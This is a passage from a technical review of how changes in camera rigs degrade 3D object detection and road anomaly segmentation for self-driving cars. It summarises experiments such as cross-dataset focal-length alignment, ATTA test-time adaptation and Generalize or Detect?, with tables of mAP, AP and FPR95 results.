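Embacher and colleagues then converted the SUV recordings into images for the subcompact rig. For each scene, they trained a neural rendering model, which learns a 3D representation from the recorded images and can draw the scene from new camera positions. Their version needs labelled boxes around moving objects, which training sets for 3D object detection normally include.

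Adapting the images reduced the average loss across the six networks from 18.5 to 7.8 points. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR recovered most of their losses, while BEVDet recovered almost nothing. Choosing a robust network worked better than adapting the data. BEVFormer trained on the original SUV images scored 50.8%, higher than any of those four networks with adapted images.

Another experiment by Embacher and colleagues may explain BEVDet's result. They redrew the SUV images from the original SUV positions, which changed their look but not the viewpoint, then trained networks on the redrawn images and tested them on the originals. BEVDet scored 24.6%, compared with 44.2% after training on the originals. The other five networks lost only four to six points.

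BEVDet seems to be sensitive to a mismatch between training and test images. It scored 38.3% when both were redrawn, so missing detail cannot explain most of its loss. Slight rendering artefacts harmed BEVDet more than moving every camera by 0.7 m. The adapted subcompact images probably contain similar artefacts, which would cancel the benefit of the correct viewpoint.

This is the closest either simulated benchmark comes to a photometric sensor shift, although neural rendering and real cameras produce different flaws. It suggests that correcting the geometry is not enough if the correction leaves traces in the image. An OOD detector trained on redrawn images could learn those traces as normal and give higher anomaly scores to real images that lack them.

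### Aligning cameras across real datasets

Before these simulated benchmarks existed, researchers compared rigs by training networks on one real dataset and testing them on another. *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example that uses six datasets: Waymo, Argoverse 2 and Lyft from the United States, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and KITTI and KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe. The main experiments use DETR3D on front-camera images, with all labels merged into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles.

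On their own datasets, the networks had an mAP between 24.5% and 58.8%. Of the 30 transfers between datasets, 28 had an mAP of 3.2% or less. The other two were the transfers between Waymo and Argoverse 2, at 8.9% and 17.4%.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that changes in focal length degrade detection, and tested this with digital zoom. They trained a network on Waymo images with a focal length of 2,070 pixels, then enlarged or reduced the test images to imitate other lenses.

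| Focal length of test images | mAP on Waymo | mAP on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,780 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| 2,070 (as in training) | 57.7 | 37.8 |
| 2,400 | 18.8 | 8.5 |
| 2,700 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

On Waymo, a focal length 14% shorter than in training lowered mAP by 78%. The streets, labels and original recordings were the same, so this is strong evidence that focal length alone can severely degrade 3D object detection. Conversely, on Argoverse 2, whose camera has a focal length of 1,780 pixels, resizing the images to match Waymo's focal length raised mAP from 7.3% to 37.8%.

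#### Three corrections

Zheng and colleagues turned this finding into a three-step method. First, they resize all images to the same focal length. Second, they adjust the size of the image patch that the network examines for each candidate object to account for how far forward the camera sits on the car. Third, they move the origin from which each dataset measures object positions, since some datasets use a point on the ground and others use a sensor on the roof.

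The table shows mAP in percent. The rightmost column gives the score of a network trained on the test dataset without any of these corrections.

| Trained on | Tested on | No correction | Same focal length | All three steps | Trained on test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 8.9 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 48.0 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 0.1 | 14.5 | 25.4 | 36.3 |
| nuScenes | Waymo | 1.1 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 58.8 |
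| nuScenes | KITTI | 0.0 | 29.7 | 33.0 | 24.5 |
| KITTI-360 | KITTI | 3.2 | 34.6 | 39.1 | 24.5 |
| KITTI | KITTI-360 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 26.1 |

Matching the focal length brings the largest gain in every row. Part of this gain comes from enlarging the images. Waymo has the longest focal length, so matching it enlarges the images from all the other datasets, which makes small objects easier to find. When Zheng and colleagues matched the focal length of KITTI-360 instead, which avoids the enlargement, the transfer from KITTI-360 to KITTI reached 18.4%, about half of the improvement.

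The change of origin also matters, although the origin is a labelling convention, not a property of the camera. Once the focal lengths matched, changing the origin raised the Waymo-trained network's average mAP on the other datasets from 16.3% to 26.4%. This figure may be optimistic, because Zheng and colleagues searched for the origins that gave the highest mAP, which requires labelled data. Adjusting the image patches did not improve the average further, but it reduced the effect of simulated random camera displacements of up to 2 m along the driving direction. These displacements lowered mAP on nuScenes from 36.3% to 27.9% without the adjustment, and from 36.9% to 35.4% with it.

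A 3D object detector can score near zero even when it finds many of the objects. After a correction for focal length, a BEVDet trained on nuScenes had an mAP of 0.2% on Argoverse 2. It had placed many objects at roughly the right spot on the ground but at the wrong height. When the evaluation ignored height, the mAP was 22.5%.

#### How much of the loss is the camera's

Zheng and colleagues argue that differences in environment cannot explain the failures, because transfer also failed between KITTI and KITTI-360, which come from the same city. The recovery in transfer from KITTI-360 to KITTI supports their argument. In the other direction, however, mAP reaches only 9.3% after all three corrections. KITTI has only about 3,700 training images, which may limit what a network can learn from it. This could also explain why networks trained on other datasets outperform KITTI-trained networks on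 KITTI's test images.

By contrast, segmentation networks kept most of their accuracy when Henriksson and colleagues moved them from Cityscapes to KITTI-360, although the cameras differed there too. This suggests that the collapse Zheng and colleagues found is mostly a failure of 3D geometry.

Even with all three corrections, the network trained on nuScenes scores about 25 points lower on Waymo than one trained on Waymo. The remaining gap comes from differences in appearance, place, traffic and labelling, along with any camera differences that the corrections miss. Zheng and colleagues could not study camera rotation because it varied too little in the datasets.

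Adding Argoverse 2 to the nuScenes training images without correction raised mAP on Waymo only from 1.1% to 5.2%. With the corrections, the same combination reached 40.7%.

### Changing the look of the training images

Geometric corrections don't change colour, contrast or texture. Qiu, Liu and colleagues address these instead in *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (2026). They study camera-radar networks transferred between View-of-Delft, a Dutch dataset, and TJ4DRadSet, a Chinese one.

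The VBS²M method changes the training images in the frequency domain. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. VBS²M changes the amplitudes according to patterns it finds in the training data and leaves the phases alone. This alters contrast and texture but mostly keeps edges in place. The network processes the original and altered images with the same radar data, and training makes the combined features less sensitive to the difference between the two images.

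The table shows mAP on the unfamiliar dataset, in percent.

| Network | Test dataset | Trained on the other dataset | With VBS²M | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | TJ4DRadSet | 22.0 | 27.4 | 35.5 |
| BEVFusion | View-of-Delft | 32.1 | 37.7 | 49.3 |
| RaCFormer | TJ4DRadSet | 25.1 | 29.7 | 40.3 |
| RaCFormer | View-of-Delft | 32.7 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| RCBEVDet | TJ4DRadSet | 22.7 | 27.1 | 37.4 |
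| RCBEVDet | View-of-Delft | 31.6 | 37.1 | 50.0 |

Detectors lose 35% to 40% of their mAP when the dataset changes, and VBS²M recovers between a quarter and two fifths of that loss without using any images from the test dataset. For RaCFormer on TJ4DRadSet, VBS²M gives a larger gain than adding 10% of the dataset's labelled training images, which gave 28.2%.

About half of RaCFormer's gain came from altering the images, and the rest came from the steps that act on the combined features. This suggests that image appearance causes some of the performance loss. But VBS²M also raised mAP slightly on the training datasets, so part of the benefit may come from better training in general. The place, vehicle, radar and mix of objects changed along with the camera, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

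Qiu and colleagues also measured how far the combined features moved when only the look of the image changed. The features moved further with ordinary training than with the study's training method, and the amount varied more from image to image. An OOD detector that measures distance in those features would respond to the same movement, so the study's method could reduce its false alarms. The method could also make the features less sensitive to the unusual texture of an unknown object, but the study did not test this because it included no unknown objects.

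### Turning dashcam video into another car's recordings

Embacher and colleagues redrew recordings from a complete rig, while *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with video from a single dashcam. The system, developed mainly at the self-driving company Waymo, turns that video into images for eight cameras and a matching LiDAR scan, so that rare events in dashcam and internet videos can be used to test self-driving cars.

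Training such a system requires recordings of the same scene from both a dashcam and the full rig, and large collections of such pairs don't exist. Wang and colleagues created them from about 100,000 ten-second recordings made by self-driving cars. They reconstructed every scene in 3D and rendered it as a dashcam might record it, varying the focal length, lens distortion and mounting position. They then trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to produce the original recordings from the artificial dashcam views.

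The described variations are geometric and don't include a dashcam's noise, compression or colour processing, which might affect an OOD detector more than the camera's position does.

To compare generated images with real ones, Wang and colleagues used Sensor2Sensor to generate the views of the eight roof cameras from the images of a real bumper camera. The generated images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the full brightness range. Some error is unavoidable because a forward-facing camera doesn't capture what is behind the car, so the model has to fill it in. In a separate test on real dashcam videos, 26 people compared the images with those from two other methods and ranked Sensor2Sensor first in 83% of cases.

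Human preference is a poor predictor of how an OOD detector would score the images. Wang and colleagues also ran existing perception networks on the generated data, but they report no mAP or mIoU, only example results that look similar to those for real data. These examples can't show whether an OOD detector would score the generated images as in-distribution, or whether the diffusion model preserves an unknown object instead of replacing it with something more common.

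### What simulation and real data leave uncontrolled

| Experiment | Camera properties that change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful CARLA Camera Rigs | Position, orientation, field of view, number of cameras | Which objects the rig can see |
| CamShift | Position | Which objects other objects hide |
| Digital zoom on Waymo | Focal length | Slight changes in sharpness |
| Transfer between the six real datasets | All | Place, traffic, labels, coordinate origin, amount of data |
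| View-of-Delft and TJ4DRadSet | All | Place, vehicle, radar, mix of objects |

The simulated experiments show most clearly what causes a loss in performance, but the size of the loss may differ on real cars. CARLA draws every image with the same software, so all the virtual cameras share the same colours and sharpness. It also has a limited set of vehicle and pedestrian models. A network may learn to rely on the exact size or appearance of these models, which could make it more or less sensitive to a new rig than a network trained on real traffic.

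Comparisons between real datasets include every difference between their cameras, including unknown ones, but the datasets also differ in location and labelling. Digital zoom avoids most of this problem by changing one property of a real recording. It works well for focal length but cannot simulate a different camera position, because that would reveal surfaces the original camera did not record.

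Two real rigs recording the same drive would combine the advantages of both approaches. Embacher and colleagues found no public dataset with two complete rigs at different heights. The closest they found was WayveScenes101, which has 101 driving scenes from four cameras and an extra forward-facing camera in a different position. For an OOD detector that works on single images, one extra camera may be enough to compare false alarms on the same stretch of road at the same moment. Comparing missed anomalies would also require labelled unknown objects in view of both cameras.

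## Methods for telling a new camera from a new object

Researchers have mainly used datasets of images from many cameras to test methods meant to help an OOD detector tolerate a new camera and still detect a new object. Some methods adapt the network to each image as it arrives, and others change what the network learns before deployment.

### Benchmarks made of web images

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) introduced RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images that show animals, rocks, lost tyres and other unexpected objects on or near roads. Its creators rescaled every image to 1280 × 720 pixels. The originals came from different cameras and probably had different sizes, so rescaling will have changed sharpness and noise by a different amount in each image.

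Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, describe how these images differ from Cityscapes. Some photographers stood beside the road, so the road surface appears in a different part of the image than it does in Cityscapes. Other images have a deliberately blurred background, which is rare in Cityscapes. The scenes also include mountain and village roads, snow, fog and darkness. Earlier OOD detectors gave high anomaly scores to blurred backgrounds and unfamiliar road surfaces. Gao and colleagues show this with example images, so the share of false alarms due to the camera is unknown.

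RoadAnomaly21, the web-image part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, was built from this dataset. Chan and colleagues added 68 images, corrected the labels and removed low-quality images, so at most 32 of its 100 test images come from the original set. The removed images may have included some of the largest sensor shifts.

A method can therefore rank highly on either benchmark by recognising unknown objects or by tolerating unfamiliar images. Chan and colleagues also ran ten methods on both RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a relabelled selection of LostAndFound images recorded with the same set-up as Cityscapes. The table shows the four methods that ranked highest or whose ranks changed most.

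| Method | AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Rank | AP on RoadAnomaly21 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 64.9 | 1 | 56.4 | 2 |
| Maximised entropy | 44.3 | 2 | 85.5 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 32.9 | 3 | 20.0 | 9 |
| Image resynthesis | 5.1 | 9 | 52.3 | 3 |

Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between the two sets of AP values is only 0.44. The cameras can't explain all of the difference in rankings, because the average anomaly covers 4.1% of the image in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.13% in Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Image resynthesis may work better on large objects.

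Small differences in results on RoadAnomaly mean little. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021), which introduced SynBoost, left the dataset out of its main experiments because it had only 60 images and inconsistent labels.

### ATTA: adapting the network to each image

Anomaly-aware test-time adaptation (ATTA) starts from a trained segmentation network and its anomaly score. For each image, it adjusts the network in two stages, computes the anomaly scores and then restores the original network. It needs no labels and no images from the new camera in advance.

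#### Correcting the normalisation

The first stage estimates whether the image as a whole has shifted. At every batch normalisation layer $l$, ATTA computes the mean $\mu_l(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l(x)$ of the features in the new image $x$. It compares them with the stored training values using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_l$, which measures how far apart two distributions are, here two normal distributions. The sum over all layers becomes a probability of domain shift, $p$:

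$$D_l = \ln\frac{\sigma_l^{tr}}{\sigma_l(x)} + \frac{\sigma_l(x)^2 + (\mu_l(x)-\mu_l^{tr})^2}{2\,(\sigma_l^{tr})^2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{a + \sum_l D_l}{b}\right)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the variation among training images. ATTA then mixes the two sets of statistics according to $p$:

$$\hat\mu_l = p\,\mu_l(x) + (1-p)\,\mu_l^{tr}, \qquad \hat\sigma_l^2 = p\,\sigma_l^2(x) + (1-p)\,(\sigma_l^{tr})^2$$

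An image that resembles the training data keeps almost all of the stored statistics, while a strongly shifted image mostly uses its own.

In the earlier example, a camera turned a standardised feature $z$ into $1.5z+1$, which raised the average squared distance of known content from 1 to 3.25 and left that of an unknown object at 4. If $p$ is 0.9, the corrected mean is 0.9 and the corrected variance is 2.125. After this correction, the average squared distance is 1.06 for known content and 3.96 for the object, so the gap between them widens from 0.75 to 2.9.

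This calculation assumes the object is too small to affect the image's statistics, but a large object can look like a domain shift. Suppose the camera hasn't changed, but an object fills 40% of the image and its features average 3 where known content averages 0, both with a variance of 1. The KL divergence for this layer is 1.22, compared with 0.72 for the camera change above. Normalising with the image's own statistics would shrink the gap in squared distance from 9 to about 0.6. RoadAnomaly21 contains objects this large, although ATTA still improved the overall results on it.

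#### Retraining without absorbing the anomaly

The second stage retrains part of the network on the image. The usual way to do this without labels is to make the network's class predictions more confident. Tent, an established adaptation method, does this and also normalises using statistics from the test images. But a sofa belongs to none of the classes. If the network gives a sofa pixel a 50% probability of being road, such training might raise this to 80%. An anomaly score equal to one minus the largest probability would then fall from 0.5 to 0.2, making the sofa look more normal.

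ATTA instead adds an "unknown" class. It fits two bell curves to the anomaly scores of all pixels in the image, treats the lower curve as known content and the upper one as anomalies, and finds the score $a(x)$ where they cross. A pixel with score $G$ gets an anomaly probability of

$$\bar G = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{G-a(x)}{b(x)}\right)$$

where $b(x)$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the image. Pixels with a probability below 0.3 count as known and those above 0.6 as unknown, while ATTA ignores the rest. One training step then makes the network more confident in both groups. Because anomalies usually cover few pixels, the unknown class gets a larger weight. Only the final classification block changes.

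ATTA depends on the original scores being roughly right. If unfamiliar asphalt forms the upper group of scores, retraining may strengthen the false alarm. This could matter most on an empty road, where the two-curve model still fits an upper group although there is no anomaly. The test sets were chosen for their anomalies, so the results don't show how ATTA behaves on hours of ordinary driving.

#### Results with and without shift

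Gao and colleagues tested ATTA mainly with PEBAL, an OOD detector that learns from outlier objects pasted into training images. Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes images with unknown objects pasted in, so it has no domain shift of its own. The team added fog, colour changes and blur to these images in software, first separately and then in random combinations.

| Alteration | PEBAL AP | PEBAL FPR95 | AP with ATTA | FPR95 with ATTA |
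|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 1.5 | 93.6 | 1.2 |
| Blur | 89.5 | 2.1 | 90.7 | 1.7 |
| Colour | 81.9 | 6.3 | 87.4 | 2.9 |
| Fog | 1.6 | 91.8 | 80.0 | 3.5 |
| Random combination | 57.0 | 97.2 | 87.1 | 2.9 |

Fog caused the collapse. Blur and colour changes, which are closer to what a new camera does, lowered PEBAL's AP by 3 and 10 points respectively, and ATTA recovered about half of each loss. These figures suggest that moderate changes of colour and sharpness do not necessarily ruin an OOD detector, although a real camera may change an image more strongly and in several ways. The results on altered images may also be slightly optimistic, because the team chose ATTA's settings on the randomly altered set.

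The next table compares ATTA with simpler adaptation on real images.

| Method | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found AP | Fishyscapes Lost & Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 45.1 | 44.6 | 58.8 | 4.8 |
| With each image's own statistics | 47.8 | 59.4 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| With Tent | 47.5 | 60.0 | 35.3 | 29.5 |
| With ATTA | 59.1 | 33.6 | 65.6 | 4.5 |

Plain adaptation seriously degrades detection on Lost & Found, where there is little shift to correct. Gao and colleagues attribute such losses to training that lowers the scores of unknown objects. However, Tent performs almost exactly as badly as the method that only replaces the normalisation statistics, so replacing them must cause most of the damage here.

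A direct test of the retraining step shows a smaller effect. ATTA's first stage alone reached 55.8% AP on RoadAnomaly. Adding retraining on the known classes alone lowered AP to 54.6%, while adding ATTA's retraining, which includes an unknown class, raised it to 59.1%. Retraining on the known classes alone appears to absorb some anomalies, but the first stage accounts for about three quarters of ATTA's total gain.

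Work on the known classes also suggests that gradient-based retraining has limits. *TestMate* (2026) found that Tent and two related methods segmented images only marginally better than an unadapted network, while a method that doesn't use gradients did 4 to 5% better than the other baselines.

The choice of network can matter more than adaptation. With a simple energy score, the DeepLabv3+ network used for PEBAL had an AP of 19.5% on RoadAnomaly, and ATTA raised this to 25.3%. Segmenter, a transformer network without batch normalisation, reached 75.6% with the same score before adaptation, and ATTA's second stage alone raised this to 84.8%.

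#### Cost in the car

On an older graphics card, ATTA took 2.7 seconds to process a 1024 × 2048 pixel image, compared with 1.2 seconds for the unadapted network. ATTA also needed almost three times the memory. Checking for a shift only once and reusing the result cuts the time to 1.5 seconds.

The last option would suit the engineer, who knows that the camera has changed. The engineer could compute stable normalisation statistics from the second car's ordinary recordings, and any one object would have little influence on them. The experiments measured the time this saves, but not its effect on detection. That effect could be tested using the unlabelled frames in ISSU's dashcam clips.

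Continuous retraining is riskier. When ATTA kept its changes from one RoadAnomaly image to the next, FPR95 rose from 33.6% to between 51% and 68%, depending on the order of the images. Successive frames from one camera are much more alike than RoadAnomaly's 60 unrelated web images, so continuous retraining might work better in a car.

### Learning the difference during training

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, train the network before deployment to distinguish the two shifts. They start from the problem that training with outlier objects also tends to raise anomaly scores for unfamiliar-looking cars and roads. Training with varied appearances has the opposite problem, because it makes the network more tolerant of new appearances but sometimes of unknown objects too.

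#### New images from old labels

The method takes the label map of a Cityscapes image, which marks where the road, cars and buildings are, and pastes in the outline of an object from another dataset. An image generator then draws a new street from this map and a text prompt, which names one of 100 cities, one of five weather conditions, day or night, and the unknown object. The network therefore receives images that show known classes with a new look beside an object from an unknown class, all in one style.

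The prompt varies the place, weather and time but always describes the images as coming from a dashcam. The generator may still vary colour and sharpness by chance.

Image generators often fail on unusual objects, so the method automatically checks that each generated object matches its outline and that a segmentation network doesn't confidently classify it as a known class. It regenerates images that fail. During training, it also ignores the 20% of generated pixels that fit their labels worst.

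#### Recalibrating the score

In place of a fixed formula, the anomaly score has weights of its own that the network learns. Let $u_i$ be the score of a known pixel in an original image, $u_c$ that of a known pixel in the redrawn version, and $u_o$ that of an unknown object. For one such set of pixels, the training loss is

$$L = \max(0, \lambda_1 - (u_o-u_i)) + \max(0, \lambda_2 - (u_o-u_c)) + \max(0, \lambda_3 + (u_c-u_i))$$

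The first two terms push the scores of unknown objects above those of known content in both the original and redrawn versions. The third lowers the score of known content that has changed only in appearance. With the margins of 10, 5 and 5 used for DeepLabv3+, scores of 0 for original road, 2 for redrawn road and 6 for a sofa give a loss of 4 + 1 + 7 = 12. Lowering the redrawn road's score to 0 reduces the loss to 9.

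Training first adjusts only the new score, with the rest of the network frozen. This step alone roughly doubled performance on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan validation sets, so the existing features held much of the information needed to find the objects. A second step also trains the features.

#### Results on data with both shifts

Two test sets contain labels for both known classes and unknown objects. ACDC-POC has 200 real street images in bad weather or at night, with unknown objects added by a generator. MUAD is fully synthetic. All networks in the table use DeepLabv3+.

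| Training | ACDC-POC AP | ACDC-POC FPR95 | ACDC-POC mIoU | MUAD AP | MUAD FPR95 | MUAD mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| Software changes to appearance | 2.1 | 72.8 | 48.6 | 1.0 | 81.1 | 29.4 |
| The same changes with outlier training | 80.7 | 1.3 | 46.8 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| *Generalize or Detect?* | 82.4 | 1.0 | 54.1 | 36.1 | 18.7 | 31.3 |

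The second row shows that varying colour, contrast and blur in training made OOD detection worse on both test sets, even though these changes imitate a new camera fairly directly. Adding outlier objects produced most of the improvement on ACDC-POC. The full method's advantage on that test set is mainly in segmenting the known classes, while on MUAD it also finds unknown objects better.

The generated images are useful only with suitable training. When Gao, Li and colleagues used them to train RPL, an earlier method that also learns from outlier objects, its AP on the RoadAnomaly21 validation images fell from 88.6% to 83.5% and its FPR95 rose from 7.2% to 23.9%. With the new loss and training steps, the same kind of network reached an AP of 93.8% and an FPR95 of 3.9%.

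Once trained, the network needs no adaptation and no images from the new camera. But neither test set isolates a change of camera. ACDC-POC adds weather and darkness to the change of recording source, and MUAD uses simulated images instead of real ones.

### Simpler changes to the training data

Outlier training can make an OOD detector sensitive to the camera. Many methods cut objects from everyday photographs and paste them into driving scenes. The objects then differ from the street in colour, sharpness and noise as well as in class. Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* that the camera model gives driving data a particular style. A network can learn to find pasted objects by the mismatch in style rather than by what makes them unknown. Such a network might later flag ordinary asphalt because it looks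 as if it came from another camera.

One method redraws each object in the style of Cityscapes before pasting it into an image. A generative model separates the style of a driving image from its content and applies that style to the object. The method then trains only the final layer of the segmentation network.

On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, style alignment raised AP by 16 to 21 points, depending on the anomaly score. With the energy score, AP rose from 52.3% to 69.9% and FPR95 fell from 11.9% to 8.4%. These improvements are good evidence that the network had been using the style mismatch. On RoadAnomaly, the complete method had an AP of 46.4%, barely above PEBAL's 45.1%, although its FPR95 was 6.5 points lower.

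The contrast makes sense because style alignment removes a misleading cue without showing the network images from a second camera. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining style alignment with methods that improve tolerance of domain shift. They also note the benefit of training on both Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, a varied collection of street images.

#### Training on several sources

Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues measured this benefit earlier, in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019). They trained the same network on Cityscapes, Vistas or both, then tested it on images from WildDash, a dataset of difficult driving scenes, with animals pasted in as unknown objects.

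| Known classes learned from | AP for pasted animals | mIoU on WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 13.9 | 11.1 |
| Vistas | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Both | 53.7 | 47.8 |

The network trained on Cityscapes alone mistook many ordinary WildDash pixels for outliers. Bevandić and colleagues think Vistas works better because its images vary more in camera, weather, time of day and resolution. The experiment can't separate the effects of these factors from each other or from the effect of the number of training images. The Cityscapes network also hardly recognised the known classes (11% mIoU), so the comparison exaggerates what a second source would add in milder conditions.

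WildDash also labels individual hazards, several of which come from the camera. The team submitted two models trained on Vistas, Cityscapes and WildDash's validation images. One had a separate output that predicted whether each pixel was an outlier, and the other used its class probabilities to detect outliers.

| Hazard | Fall in mIoU, separate outlier output | Fall in mIoU, class probabilities |
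|---|---|---|
| Blur | 14% | 11% |
| Lens distortion | 22% | 7% |
| Overexposure | 35% | 24% |
| Underexposure | 25% | 30% |
| Dirty windscreen | 9% | 6% |

Both models used a fixed outlier threshold of 0.5, and pixels they flagged lost their class label. In the example images, the model with the separate output flagged entire scenes that were distorted or overexposed, despite training on several sources. This closely resembles the false alarms in the engineer's second car. The hazards still occur in different scenes, so the percentages do not isolate the camera's effect.

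### How the methods compare

Three of the methods have results on RoadAnomaly with the same version of DeepLabv3+. The figures come from separate papers.

| Method | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 45.1 | 44.6 | 49.1 | 40.8 |
| Style alignment, energy score | 46.4 | 38.1 | – | – |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 59.1 | 33.6 | 67.0 | 31.6 |
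| *Generalize or Detect?* | 74.6 | 16.1 | 88.1 | 8.2 |

*Generalize or Detect?* is clearly ahead on these mixed-camera images. With Mask2Former, its AP on RoadAnomaly rises to 90.2%, compared with 85.4% for RbA, which uses a larger feature extractor. EAM scores higher on RoadAnomaly21 (93.8% against 91.9%), but it was also trained on Vistas. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the camera set-up matches the training data, style alignment scores 70.9% and ATTA 65.6%. A method's lead can therefore depend on how much the test images differ from those taken with the training camera.

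Newer methods add information from language. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) found that image-only methods tend to give high anomaly scores to ordinary regions, and it uses text features to lower them. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses a model that links images with text. Both papers test on RoadAnomaly, SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes, so their results still don't separate the effect of the camera from that of other changes. Processing video doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since the new video method in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* also produced false positives on Indian roads.

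The 2026 method SAFe lost fewer than five points of AP on ISSU's dashcam frames, which is the most relevant result for a change of camera. ATTA and *Generalize or Detect?* appeared before ISSU, and running them on ISSU's two test sets would give a fairer comparison than RoadAnomaly does.

The methods also place different demands on the engineer.

| Method | Closest test to a change of camera | Work before deployment | Extra work in the car |
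|---|---|---|---|
| ATTA | Blur and colour changes in software | None | 1.25 to 2.25 times the usual processing time |
| *Generalize or Detect?* | None separate from place, weather or simulation | Generate images and retrain | None |
| Style alignment | None | Redraw outlier objects and retrain the final layer | None |
| Several training sources | Distortion, blur and exposure in WildDash | Collect labelled images from several sources and retrain | None |

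All of these methods may still need a new threshold for a new camera, because AUROC, AP and FPR95 don't change when every score rises or falls by the same amount. Even ATTA, which calibrates an anomaly probability for each image, has no published false alarm rate for a threshold set on one camera and used on another.
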